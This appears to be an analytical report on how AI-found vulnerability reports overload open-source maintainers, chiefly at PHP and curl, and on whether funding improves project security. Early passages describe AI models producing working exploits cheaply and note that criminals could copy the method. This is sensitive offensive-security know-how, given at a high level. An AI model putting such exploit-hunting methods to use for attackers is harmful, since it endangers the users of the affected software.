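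The model worked for just over ten hours, not a few minutes, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. The researchers adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem and told the model to spend at least six hours on the task. Very little of this time was human labor, so ten hours for $25 is still a drastic change from the months of manual code review that Searchlight Cyber says such a discovery could otherwise take.

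In April, Calif asked Claude to check a widely used variant of the mail server qmail and got a working exploit after one prompt and 101 minutes. In August, it reported two ways to take over a Mac remotely, found in four hours. These results include a working attack, which usually takes more effort than finding a flaw. A model might well find a simpler flaw in a less carefully examined program within minutes.

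But companies write about their successes, and the price of a successful search leaves out the searches that found nothing. OpenAI's Linux run gives a better average because it counts the whole run, which cost $1.2 million at the company's normal prices for using the model, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. That includes confirming the flaws and generating patches, but not the salaries of the people who built the system. The cost per flaw is well above a few dollars, but it is still very little for a confirmed flaw in one of the most closely studied programs in the world.

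Quintin's one-line prompt is weaker evidence because it was probably Chainguard's, and Chainguard already had a hint about PHP. A person without such a hint would have to try many programs and would not know when to stop. Calif also reported that earlier AI audits had missed the flaw, which suggests that a simple request did not reliably work before October, although Chainguard may have had a better model by then.

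Nearly all the people in these accounts are professional security researchers, so their results are little evidence of what an amateur could do. The security company Forescout tested a range of models in 2026 and found that all of them could complete two basic vulnerability research tasks. Half produced a simple exploit on their own, but only two managed one in a more complex setting. Forescout's researchers also found four new flaws in openNDS, a program for Wi-Fi login pages, after switching from simple prompts to specialized systems that guide the AI through the work. What people can do also depends on what AI companies permit. Techzine notes that OpenAI allowed a fairly broad range of security work on GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was more restrictive.

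An amateur could still benefit from methods that professionals have published. Searchlight Cyber warns that criminal groups and governments can use the same approach. The firm's own experience shows that attackers may not need researchers' help to find flaws. When it used AI to find several critical flaws in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, it learned that attackers had already been using one of them for two months.

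## Why small projects cannot keep up with the reports

A vulnerability report is a claim that somebody has to check. AI has made these reports much easier to produce. It has also made some of the checking and fixing easier, but that work still depends on people who know the code well, and a project may have only a few of them.

### From report to release

The first part of this work, which maintainers call triage, is finding out whether a report is real, new and serious, and deciding what to do first. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes the whole process, and other projects follow roughly the same steps.

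The Foundation advises maintainers to start with a short reply acknowledging the report within a few days, even before assessing it, because reporters who hear nothing may lose patience and publish it. The report and all work on it stay private until a fix is out.

Next, the maintainer has to reproduce the fault. Reports often include a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the fault. It is a stranger's code, designed to break software, and the maintainer's computer usually holds the keys for publishing new versions. The Foundation therefore tells maintainers to run it only in an isolated environment. Many maintainers do not accept a report until they have a test that fails because of the fault.

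Alexandre Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) describes how the team responsible for PHP itself tries to reproduce each reported fault. It tests on Linux, macOS, Windows or any other system the report concerns, using copies of PHP with built-in checks for memory errors. A crash that appears on only one unusual build is weak evidence of a problem in the PHP that people use.

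AI probably helps most with this step. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reporters used to find building a good demonstration really complicated and now need only a prompt or two. The PHP team uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI tool for approved defenders, to follow a proof of concept through PHP's code and check whether the claimed damage is possible.

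The maintainer also has to check whether someone has already reported the flaw. Duplicates are common because several people run the same AI tools on the same code, and two reports may describe the same flaw differently. AI saves time here too. Daubois says it helps the PHP team spot reports with the same root cause and choose which to read first.

Judging severity is harder to automate. The maintainer needs to know what kind of application is affected, which input an attacker controls, and what the attacker gains. A crash can be real without being a vulnerability. For example, PHP's policy excludes attacks that start with someone running malicious PHP code on the server, because that person can already do whatever PHP allows. Stenberg finds that AI models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though he adds that human reporters are too.

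In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October 6 talk, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing reports takes "hours to days per issue", but fixing a flaw the team has confirmed is usually quick. PHP2Shell was an exception because every proposed fix risked causing trouble elsewhere. Even when a fix is easy, the PHP Foundation advises maintainers to search the rest of the code for the same mistake before publishing, since other people will search for it afterwards. AI can draft a patch, but someone who understands the surrounding code has to decide whether it is right. In PHP, a person writes or reviews every patch.

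Maintainers then have to add the fix to each older version the project supports, where the code around the fault may differ. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 23, 2026*, one of the emails he sends most weeks, reports spending a whole week putting 93 vulnerability fixes into three older versions of curl, with some help from a colleague.

The last steps are to release the fixed version and notify users through an advisory. The Foundation recommends publishing the fixed version first and the advisory within minutes or hours, so that attackers have little time to study the fix before users know about it. AI can suggest a severity score for the advisory, but the list of affected versions needs care because Composer, a tool that installs PHP packages, automatically refuses any version that an advisory lists as vulnerable. In April 2026, GitHub changed the version numbers in an advisory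 for PHPUnit, a testing tool. Overnight, Composer began refusing all older versions of PHPUnit, including some that had never had the flaw.

The notice also creates work for other projects. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) summarizes an article by six computer scientists and explains that an application may contain many open-source components, each needing its own patch and new release, in sequence.

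### PHP's weekly load

From July 1 to October 14, 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs, about one a week. It also closed 106 reports, about seven a week, that did not describe vulnerabilities, duplicated reports already in the queue or could not be reproduced.

These are the reports the team finished. It may well have received more, since Daubois says there is still a backlog. Several reports can also lead to a single CVE, as happened with PHP2Shell.

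Daubois doesn't say how long each report takes, so any estimate of the hours rests on assumptions. In the October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000 before anyone fixed anything. This is a useful lower limit, because Stenberg's own figure of "hours to days" suggests that half an hour is optimistic for a careful report about a complicated program.

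The table applies three sets of assumptions to PHP's average week of seven dismissed reports and one published flaw.

| Assumption | Time to dismiss a report | Time to confirm, fix and publish a flaw | Total per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Light | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Middle | 2 hours | 24 hours | 38 hours |
| Heavy | 8 hours | 40 hours | 96 hours |

The middle case is roughly one full-time job. Under the heavy assumptions, the team would need more than two full-time people, and dismissing reports would take more of their time than fixing flaws. Daubois gives some support for the higher figures, writing that a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm.

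These totals exclude PHP2Shell, which the team published a week after Daubois's count. The PHP Foundation says that several people worked on it full time from August 11, and eventually through weekends and around the clock. Even if only two people worked on it 40 hours a week for ten weeks, that would be 800 hours, compared with 570 for all the other reports together under the middle assumptions. One serious flaw can therefore take more time than months of ordinary triage, and ordinary reports keep arriving while the team works on it.

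### How a backlog grows

A backlog grows whenever new reports require more hours than a team has for them. A team with 40 hours a week for security reports can finish eight a week if each takes five hours on average, which is close to the middle estimate for PHP. The next table shows how many unfinished reports this team would have after 13 weeks if it began with none.

| New reports per week | Hours needed per week | Backlog after 13 weeks |
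|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 26 |
| 12 | 60 | 52 |
| 16 | 80 | 104 |

A temporary increase in reports can leave a lasting backlog. If the team received 12 reports a week for three months and then eight a week again, 52 unhandled reports would remain, because the new ones would take up all its time. A helper who gave ten hours a week could clear two of them a week and would need half a year to finish.

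The PHP Foundation has hired help on about this scale. In July, it announced in *Welcoming Alexandre Daubois to The PHP Foundation* (2026) that Daubois would spend "a few hours a week" on security reports. It said that a very small team was finding it harder to keep up with new reports and deal with existing problems.

AI can reduce the time each report takes, but only a large reduction would offset a large increase in volume. In the example, cutting the average from five hours to four would let the team finish ten reports a week. If it received 12 a week, it would still fall behind, though more slowly.

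A team can also deal with the most dangerous reports first, which makes a backlog less harmful than its size suggests. But it has to do some triage to identify them, and a low rating can turn out to be wrong. The PHP memory flaw waited for two years partly because nobody knew how to exploit it.

Reports also arrive unevenly. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, wrote that curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, on a public holiday. Two years earlier, the project would have received that many in two months. The team worked through most of them quickly because nobody knew when the next such day would come.

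### What happened to curl

Stenberg started curl almost 30 years ago. He estimates that it has about 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions, printers, games consoles and other things.

The project used to pay a bug bounty to people who reported real vulnerabilities. The money also attracted people who sent in whatever an AI model had produced. In the October slides, Stenberg gives the example of a report that attributed a flaw to a nonexistent function and described a crash that did not happen. According to *How AI Broke Open Source Security* (2026), a blog post by HeroDevs, which sells support for outdated software, the share of valid reports fell from one in six to one in 20 or 30, and none of the first 20 reports of 2026 was genuine.

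At the end of January, Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for reports. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub. On February 25, in *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), he called the move to GitHub a mistake and said that curl would return to HackerOne.

The false reports then nearly disappeared. Ending the payments removed one reason to send them, but AI models were improving at the same time, so it is unclear from curl's experience how much each contributed. By April 11, reports overall were still arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. They were now of high quality, though most still described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. The team confirmed one of that week's seven reports as a vulnerability. HeroDevs puts the confirmed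 share in April at 15% to 16%, about the same as before the false reports.

Accurate reports turned out to be harder on the team than false ones. A maintainer who recognizes an invented function can close the report, but a detailed and correct report takes longer to understand and often leads to a fix. In *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), published on May 26, Stenberg wrote that he was working through security reports almost every day. More than one a day was arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate. He had already been working about 50 hours a week and was now working more. His wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and he was worried about his teammates.

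In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg said he had apologized to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. He also stopped giving talks until September, for the sake of his sanity. Zhou recounts in *Open Source Security* that curl then paused vulnerability reports for all of July, except for emergencies from customers with a support contract.

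By early September the team was briefly coping again. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 13, 2026*, reported that he had finally cleared the inbox and written advisories for 13 confirmed flaws. Before the week was over, half a dozen new reports were waiting.

curl's next release came early because Anthropic had found a flaw that the team rated "high". According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, curl had published only two other flaws at that level since 2021, most recently in 2023. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* noted that the release fixed 24 vulnerabilities after a six-week cycle instead of the usual eight. The team also had to prepare 55 patches for older versions.

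### curl's decision to work in public

After that release, the reports reached about ten a day. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that he had spent most of the week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them.

By then the curl team had decided to stop handling minor flaws in secret. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from October 26, people should post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, while high and critical ones would stay private. In recent years, the team had quickly rated more than 90% of submissions below high severity. Stenberg wrote that all key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink".

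Working in public lets more people share the work that each report requires, though Stenberg acknowledges that it does not reduce that work. Outsiders can help judge a report, write the fix and check that it is complete. But attackers can also read about a flaw before users have a corrected version. Stenberg calls this unfortunate and sees no way around it, so the policy covers only the less serious flaws.

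Ignoring those flaws would not work, because if a project refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and someone else will assign one. But the team can be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg says that AI models often find bizarre combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, and that the people running the models are eager to call every small discrepancy a security problem.

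Many people still tell Stenberg to ignore "AI slop", a term for careless, low-quality AI output. He replies that this advice is out of date. Curl has received almost no made-up reports since spring, and AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports it received in the last few months. These reports are typically accurate, though much too long. Ignoring a real flaw because an AI model found it would leave curl's users exposed.

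A batch of findings from Anthropic in November shows what accurate reports can still cost a project. curl had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects at no cost to their maintainers' own machines. On November 5 the team received a single automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

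- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong. Its suggested change would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified real problems, which is a good result by the usual test of accuracy. But only 11% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, which is a poor result, although the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs still had no fix. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

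The pressure then eased for a while. In the week before Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, the project received eight reports and confirmed none. But Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* reported another 25 findings from Anthropic, all of low severity. The team postponed them until after its December 9 release, for which it already had 19 CVEs to publish and 43 patches to prepare for older versions.

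AI has also brought curl more contributors. By November 21, the project had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and Stenberg says that many of them got at least some help from AI. Public reports make it easier for newcomers to find something to fix. But the team has to review their contributions, and in October it limited each person to two open proposals at a time because quality was uneven. Stenberg considers the newcomers a good thing in the long run, but for now he spends more of his time checking other people's work.

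So far, curl has kept up with the reports only by postponing improvements, closing its private inbox for a month, no longer keeping minor flaws secret and becoming stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, said it was a challenge to find room to develop curl at all.

The October slides list more than two dozen other projects that are overloaded with security reports, including Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and Django. Because the list includes only projects with the problem, it cannot show how common the problem is. Zhou, who runs open-source funding programs at Amazon's cloud business, says maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source vulnerabilities that AI had revealed in a few months. The figure is low partly because many of the flaws were new, and even a well-staffed project can take weeks to fix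 one.

### PHP's second round of critical flaws

PHP's maintainers also got little rest after October. On November 19, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported fixes for seven more critical flaws. An attacker could use them to crash the process that answers visitors' requests, or to remotely run code with that process's permissions. One of the seven existed because the fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete.

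The PHP team searched for other instances of the faulty pattern during the ten-week embargo but still left a gap. This supports the Foundation's advice to search for similar mistakes before publishing, but also shows how hard that is in a program as large and old as PHP.

At curl, Stenberg has seen many researchers give fixes to AI models as soon as the project announces them, looking for omissions or similar mistakes nearby. The same thing may have happened to PHP, whose October fixes received far more attention than usual. Audits already under way, such as the one by Trail of Bits, may instead have found some of the November flaws.

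Whatever the source, a published fix can bring in new reports. The backlog calculation above assumes that finishing a report only removes work, so it underestimates the backlog for a closely watched project.

### Who does the work at PHP

Quintin writes that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, told Reuters that she is its only full-time employee and that it has 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Its board members are unpaid. Radar Digital's *PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee* (2026), which reports the interview, adds that proposals to change PHP's code have almost doubled in a year, without a matching increase in contributors.

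An international community develops PHP alongside these 15 people. The security team is separate from the Foundation, and Daubois describes it as a mix of community members and developers whom the Foundation pays. According to the Foundation, the paid developers do most of the security work.

But a paid contractor may have very little time to give. Daubois, for example, is also chief technology officer of another company. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) announces Scherzer's short-term appointment under a grant. He handles reports that do not qualify as vulnerabilities but point to something worth strengthening. Barron expects this work to prevent future reports. It also spares the people dealing with real vulnerabilities a time-consuming job.

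Volunteers still do some essential jobs. After the PHP project moved its October release forward, volunteer Ondřej Surý prepared packages for users to install, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Most users cannot install a fix until somebody packages it.

Quintin correctly describes the group as small but omits that some of its members are paid. "A few part-time contractors and volunteers" would be more accurate. It would also make the problem clearer, because the team still has a backlog even though companies already fund PHP's security work. The Foundation has an interest in stressing the shortage, since Daubois and Barron were both appealing for money, but the staff numbers are specific and consistent with the hiring announcements.

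### OpenSSL, SQLite and curl

Quintin's other examples, OpenSSL and SQLite, fit the description less well. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer when Heartbleed became public in 2014, but it has since gained paid staff. Two linked organizations, the OpenSSL Foundation and the OpenSSL Corporation, now support its development, and the Corporation sells support contracts to businesses.

SQLite has a very small team, but its main developers are professionals. Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, works on it with a few colleagues at his company, Hwaci, which sells support. Businesses can also pay to join a consortium that funds development. The team generally does not accept code from outsiders, so SQLite depends much less on volunteers than most open-source projects do. Even if Hipp and his colleagues are well paid, they could stop, and few other people would know the code as well.

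Paid and unpaid work overlap at curl. In *The 2026 curl team*, Stenberg (2026) lists six security team members and calls membership an unpaid volunteer role. HeroDevs likewise describes Stenberg as an unpaid maintainer. Yet curl has been his full-time job since 2019, and customers with support contracts pay for his work and that of some colleagues. The contracts cover support and secure releases, and the security team's duties are additional to that work.

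### How many maintainers a project has

A few famous projects are a poor guide to staffing at the thousands of less famous ones. A broader study appeared on October 20, the day before the PHP release. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* that the study found almost half of all critical open-source projects depend on one or two people, who earn little for the work. Programmers often describe this risk using a project's "bus factor", the smallest number of people whose loss would stall it.

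Such a figure depends heavily on which projects count as critical and who counts as a maintainer. For example, 1,545 people have written at least one accepted change to curl, but only 14 had made ten or more in 2026 by late November, and six people assess its private security reports.

The study fits Quintin's concern about concentration better than his emphasis on volunteers. A low-paid maintainer is not a volunteer, and even a project with one well-paid maintainer would be in trouble if that person fell ill during an emergency. The study also suggests that curl and PHP, despite their difficulties, are better off than many projects. A maintainer who works alone has nobody to help with a batch of 45 findings or review the fixes.

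### The evidence on burnout

Quintin says burnout among maintainers is worse than ever. Stenberg gives the most detailed evidence of strain in 2026, describing his hours, his wife's concern, his fears for his colleagues and the work he has given up. He says the pressure is mainly mental. The team could ignore the reports, but its members feel responsible for software that runs on billions of devices.

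Daniel Gustafsson left curl's security team in October. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts internet connections, have announced that they will stop working on it from April 2027. Stenberg doubts that a skilled new team will appear by then and says curl may have to drop support for the library. People leave projects for many reasons, and neither departure proves burnout.

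Showing that burnout is worse than ever would require asking a broad group of maintainers the same questions over several years. According to an article by computer scientists that Zorz summarizes, numbers for the whole field are hard to collect because each open-source project governs itself. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that the people handling security reports at some heavily used projects are under exceptional strain.

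Stenberg earns a full-time income from curl but still cannot do all the work comfortably. He wants more companies to pay so that the project can hire more developers and spread the work among them. When he made that appeal in May, he added that it was already a little late for the short term.

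## Does money make open-source software safer?

Money can prevent emergencies like PHP's only if dangerous flaws go unfixed for lack of funding. Quintin's one example is the PHP memory flaw, for which the developers had already drafted several fixes but could not choose between them.

### The audit that led to the flaw

In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, paid for it, and the nonprofit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund organized it. Over two months, researchers from Quarkslab read PHP's code, tested it as it ran and checked its cryptography.

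The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 findings, 17 of which affected security. Three of those were high severity, five medium and nine low. The Foundation wrote that PHP's developers had dealt with all of them. According to a message on the open-source security mailing list oss-sec, one of the four resulting CVE records was still unpublished, and Quarkslab was withholding the details until the fixes were in place. The message does not connect that flaw to PHP2Shell.

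The budget was too small to cover all of PHP, so the auditors examined only the parts that seemed most critical. DevClass' *PHP security audit of critical code reveals flaws, fixed in new release* lists several, including the MySQL database driver, the code that reads web requests, and the cryptographic functions. Memory management and error handling, where the PHP2Shell flaws were, are not on that list. With more money, experienced auditors might have examined that code two years before Calif did.

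The audit still led to the discovery of the memory flaw, because a developer found it while fixing one of Quarkslab's findings. Public money had paid for the audit, and the Foundation was paying the developer. So funding helped people find this flaw, but it didn't get it fixed.

### Why the fix stalled

Nearly every request to a PHP site passes through the faulty code, so any repair could easily break something else. According to the PHP Foundation, the security team developed several fixes, and each had a serious drawback:

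- Some existing PHP programs would stop working.
- Attackers would gain new ways to crash or overload servers.
- Outside developers would have to change their extensions, the add-ons that give PHP extra functions. Constantin puts the number of affected extensions in the thousands, and the team thought it would be impossible to coordinate the changes.

The team made decisions by consensus, but its members struggled to choose a fix and feared the consequences of releasing the wrong one. The flaw also seemed less urgent than others because there was no working attack. The few developers who knew PHP's engine well enough to judge the options had many other duties. Work on a fix stopped and restarted repeatedly over several months.

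Greig reports that officials "took no action" in 2024, which conflicts with the Foundation's account of competing fixes. Either way, website owners got no update. But PHP already had people who could recognize the problem and draft a repair, which matters for Quintin's argument.

The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" in a post that also asks for money, so it had a reason to blame a lack of resources. Its admission that the security team's decision process had also failed is more convincing, because asking for money gave it no reason to say so.

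The events after August 11, 2026 offer a rough test of the two explanations. The code was as delicate as before, yet the team had a fix ready in about ten weeks. Calif had shown that an attack was possible, and the Foundation had put several people on the problem full time. The team had also started changing its decision process at some point after the 2024 stall. Because these changes overlapped, it's impossible to say exactly how much each one helped. Calif's proof was probably the most important, because it made it much harder to defend continuing to release nothing, which until then could look like the cautious choice.

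### What more money could have changed

The Foundation says that several people could not have worked on the flaw full time without its funding. This is believable, because volunteers with other jobs can rarely take ten weeks off.

Funding also gave PHP an organization that could seek help from others. Daubois says the project got access to Claude Mythos mostly through the Foundation's connections at Alpha-Omega. The Foundation also got PHP into the OpenAI program under which Calif did its audit. A maintainer working alone could apply for such programs too, but would have to find time between security reports.

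In 2024, more money could have paid someone to take over an engine expert's other duties so the expert could settle on a fix. It could also have paid a specialist to look for a working exploit. But that search might well have failed, since Wiz's researchers thought building one was close to the limit of what people could do without AI. A failed search could even have strengthened the case for waiting.

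More money alone would not have changed the consensus rule. A larger team might even have found consensus harder to reach, because more people would have had to agree. Money would not have prevented the October leak either. Funding probably did more to speed up the 2026 repair than a lack of funding did to cause the 2024 delay.

### The move to majority decisions

The security team has started changing its process to allow majority decisions, and it now encourages compromise. In October the Foundation described this work as ongoing. A majority can choose the least harmful of several bad fixes even if some members still prefer another.

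It can also choose badly, because on a small team the person who knows the code best may be in the minority. The team's old fear of releasing the wrong fix was reasonable too. A mistake in PHP's engine can affect a large part of the web, and even the October fix was incomplete.

According to Greig, the Foundation also said publicly that its leaders would now hear "much sooner" about a serious vulnerability when difficult trade-offs were holding up the fix. The leaders could then look for money, people or outside advice. They might not be able to impose a decision, because the security team runs separately from the Foundation.

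These reforms need little money, but they need somebody with the time to notice that a fix has stalled. The Foundation credits its security engineer, Volker Dusch, whose team was established with a grant from Alpha-Omega, with greatly improving communication between the two groups. Poor decision-making is therefore partly connected to a lack of resources, since a paid coordinator can help a team make decisions.

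### Whether funded projects have better security practices

PHP is only one project, but *O$$ Security* (2024), a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for a link between funding and security across many. It examined general funding, which maintainers can spend as they like, rather than payments for a particular security task.

The researchers took the 1,000 most popular packages from each of two collections of reusable code, PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript. They used an automated tool to look for six kinds of funding:

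- GitHub Sponsors payments to the organization behind a project
- GitHub Sponsors payments to any of its top three contributors
- Tidelift, a company that passes money from businesses to maintainers
- Open Collective, a fundraising platform
- NumFOCUS, a nonprofit that supports scientific software
- Google Summer of Code, which pays new contributors

To measure security, they used Scorecard, a program that rates a project's practices from 0 to 10. It checks, for example, whether developers review each other's changes and whether they sign their releases so that users can detect tampering.

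Python projects funded through Tidelift, Open Collective or organizational sponsorship scored about one point or more above unfunded projects. In npm, only Open Collective and organizational sponsorship were associated with higher overall scores. Sponsoring individual developers did not appear to make a difference. Python projects with at least two funding sources and npm projects with at least three also scored higher.

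The study's short answer to whether more money leads to better security is "kind of". But it recorded only whether a project had each type of funding, not how much, so a project with one small donor could look the same as one whose sponsors paid a full salary. The study also left out engineers whom companies lend to projects, although people are half of what Quintin asks companies to contribute.

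The cause could also run in the other direction. A well-organized project may find it easier to attract sponsors, and its maintainers have more time to look for them. Part of the link in Tidelift's case comes from its rules, which require projects to publish a security policy, and having one counts toward their Scorecard score. A policy helps people report flaws but doesn't fix them.

The Atlantic Council also describes a trial by Tidelift in which the money clearly came before the improvements. Tidelift paid the maintainers of 26 projects to improve some of their Scorecard results and followed them for 20 months. The projects' scores rose steadily, while those of other projects stayed level or fell. The trial was small, its comparison group was poorly defined, and the payments rewarded the same scores that Tidelift used to measure success. Afterwards, 55% of the participating maintainers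 were neutral about continuing the work without payment or unlikely to do so. Paying maintainers apparently can improve their practices, but they may stop some of them when the payments end.

### GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund

GitHub started its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024 to pay for security improvements more directly. Each project gets three weeks of training with security experts and $10,000. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, $6,000 is paid during the training and $2,000 at each of two check-ins, after six and 12 months.

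GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* puts the payment at about $500 an hour, which implies roughly 20 hours of work. The fund is therefore more like a well-paid course than a salary for maintenance.

| Sessions | Projects | Funding | Main results GitHub reported |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 and 2 | 71 | about $710,000 | more than 1,100 scanner findings fixed; more than 50 CVEs issued |
| 3 | 67 | $670,000 | 99% of projects finished with core GitHub security features turned on |
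| 1 to 3 together | 138 | $1.38 million | 191 CVEs issued; more than 600 leaked secrets found and resolved |
| 4 | 50 | more than $500,000 | mostly descriptions and comments from participants |

The 1,100 findings came from CodeQL, GitHub's automatic code scanner. GitHub calls them vulnerabilities, but a scanner's warning doesn't prove that an attacker could use a flaw. The much smaller number of CVEs suggests that many of the findings were minor, although some projects may have fixed real flaws without registering them.

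The clearest gain probably comes from cancelling leaked secrets, which are passwords and access keys that developers have accidentally left where other people can find them. An attacker may be able to use one immediately, without any skill in finding vulnerabilities.

All these results come from GitHub, which had no comparison group. The maintainers had applied to join, so many probably already wanted to improve their security and might have done some of the work anyway. GitHub also counts turning on its own security features as a success. In the first two sessions, 80% of projects turned on at least three.

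In its summary of what worked, GitHub wrote that "Money matters, but timeboxing matters more", because the three-week limit kept people focused. The maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging program, said that such training five years earlier might have prevented Log4Shell, the flaw that caused a worldwide emergency in 2021. They were praising the training, but the payment may have helped maintainers find time for it.

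curl took part in the third session, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*, and its maintainers said the program assured them that they were on the right track. In 2026, security reports overwhelmed them anyway. Training can improve how a project handles reports, but 20 paid hours cannot cover months of extra work.

Other programs that pay for specific security work publish similar totals. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, reports in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that more than 60 critical projects received direct security funding. The reported results were 52 fixed vulnerabilities, five new systems for testing software with unusual input, and six threat models, which set out how someone might attack a program. At least in this case, the money paid for identifiable repairs, but the total doesn't show how many of them the projects would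 have made without the funding.

### What public funding changed at four projects

In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) tried to answer that kind of question for larger grants by estimating how funded projects would have developed without the Sovereign Tech Agency's money. Domenech Burin is a data scientist at the agency, so the study evaluated a program run by the researcher's own employer.

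The study covers 12 code repositories, where projects keep their code and its history. They belong to curl, PyPI, the Fortran programming language and RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby language. The agency's contracts start at €50,000 and last six to 24 months. For comparison, Domenech Burin chose 62 unfunded repositories that were similarly important to other software.

The method, called generalized synthetic control, first identifies patterns that the unfunded repositories share over time, such as a general rise in activity. It then measures how closely each funded repository followed these patterns before its contract began, and uses this to predict what would have happened without the money. The estimated effect of the funding is the difference between what actually happened and this prediction.

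The table converts the study's results into percentages. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the funding had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individual code changes (commits) | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.038 |
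| Accepted changes | +176% | 0.040 |
| New bug reports and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed bug reports and requests | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

Funding was clearly associated with faster development, but the study found no significant increase in contributors, closed reports or releases. Domenech Burin infers that the existing contributors did more work and that "money alone does not resolve the binding constraint of maintainer capacity".

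That reading is reasonable for contributors, where the estimated change was close to zero, but less convincing for the backlog. Closed reports rose by an estimated 127%, similar to the rise in proposed changes, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. With only 12 funded repositories, the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

The estimate for releases is a fall of almost half, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the fall is real, it could matter for security, because many users receive fixes only when a project issues a new version. But a project can also put more fixes into fewer releases, and the model predicted releases poorly even before the funding began.

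Some of the extra activity is the work the agency paid for. Its contract with curl, for example, covered 122 known bugs, and fixing them meant more code changes. This shows that the money got work done, but not that it made the projects permanently stronger.

Domenech Burin chose the four projects from a portfolio of 187, partly because they were among the first to receive money. Projects the agency had shortlisted but could not afford to fund would have made a better comparison group, but they had not agreed to let researchers use their data.

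Smaller, less formal payments have a weaker record. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026), a study of Python packages, cites earlier research finding that donations did not consistently lead to more development. Donations often come without an agreement about what the maintainer will do, while the German agency pays for specified tasks.

### From better practices to fewer attacks

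None of these studies measures whether funding led to fewer successful attacks. Reviewing code and signing releases should make software safer, and fixing bugs can remove vulnerabilities. But the Atlantic Council says researchers still need to test how well Scorecard's checks predict actual security.

The number of published vulnerabilities (CVEs) is a misleading measure of a project's safety. The 2024 audit of PHP led to four more CVEs because people had looked harder at its code, and GitHub presents 191 new CVEs as a success for the same reason. A neglected project may have none because nobody has checked.

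Counting the flaws that attackers use makes more sense, but there are very few of them. At Brandefense's rate of about three per thousand, 0.6 of the 191 CVEs from GitHub's first three sessions would be on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Even if the fund halved the number of exploited flaws, nobody could distinguish the drop from chance.

FIRST's broader estimate of 5% would give about ten. Researchers might notice a large change in that number, but they would have to wait for the attacks to come to light and compare the funded projects with similar unfunded ones. The lack of proof that funding prevents attacks is therefore not evidence that it doesn't.

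A more practical measure is how long a project takes to release a fix after learning of a serious flaw. This measure also best fits Quintin's claim that more resources would help maintainers deal with dangerous problems. The Atlantic Council considered it, but found that the data are expensive to collect and often incomplete. The council also suggests a trial that awards funding to projects at random, so that the best-organized projects wouldn't get most of the money and make the funding look more effective than it was.

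### Whether money can produce experts

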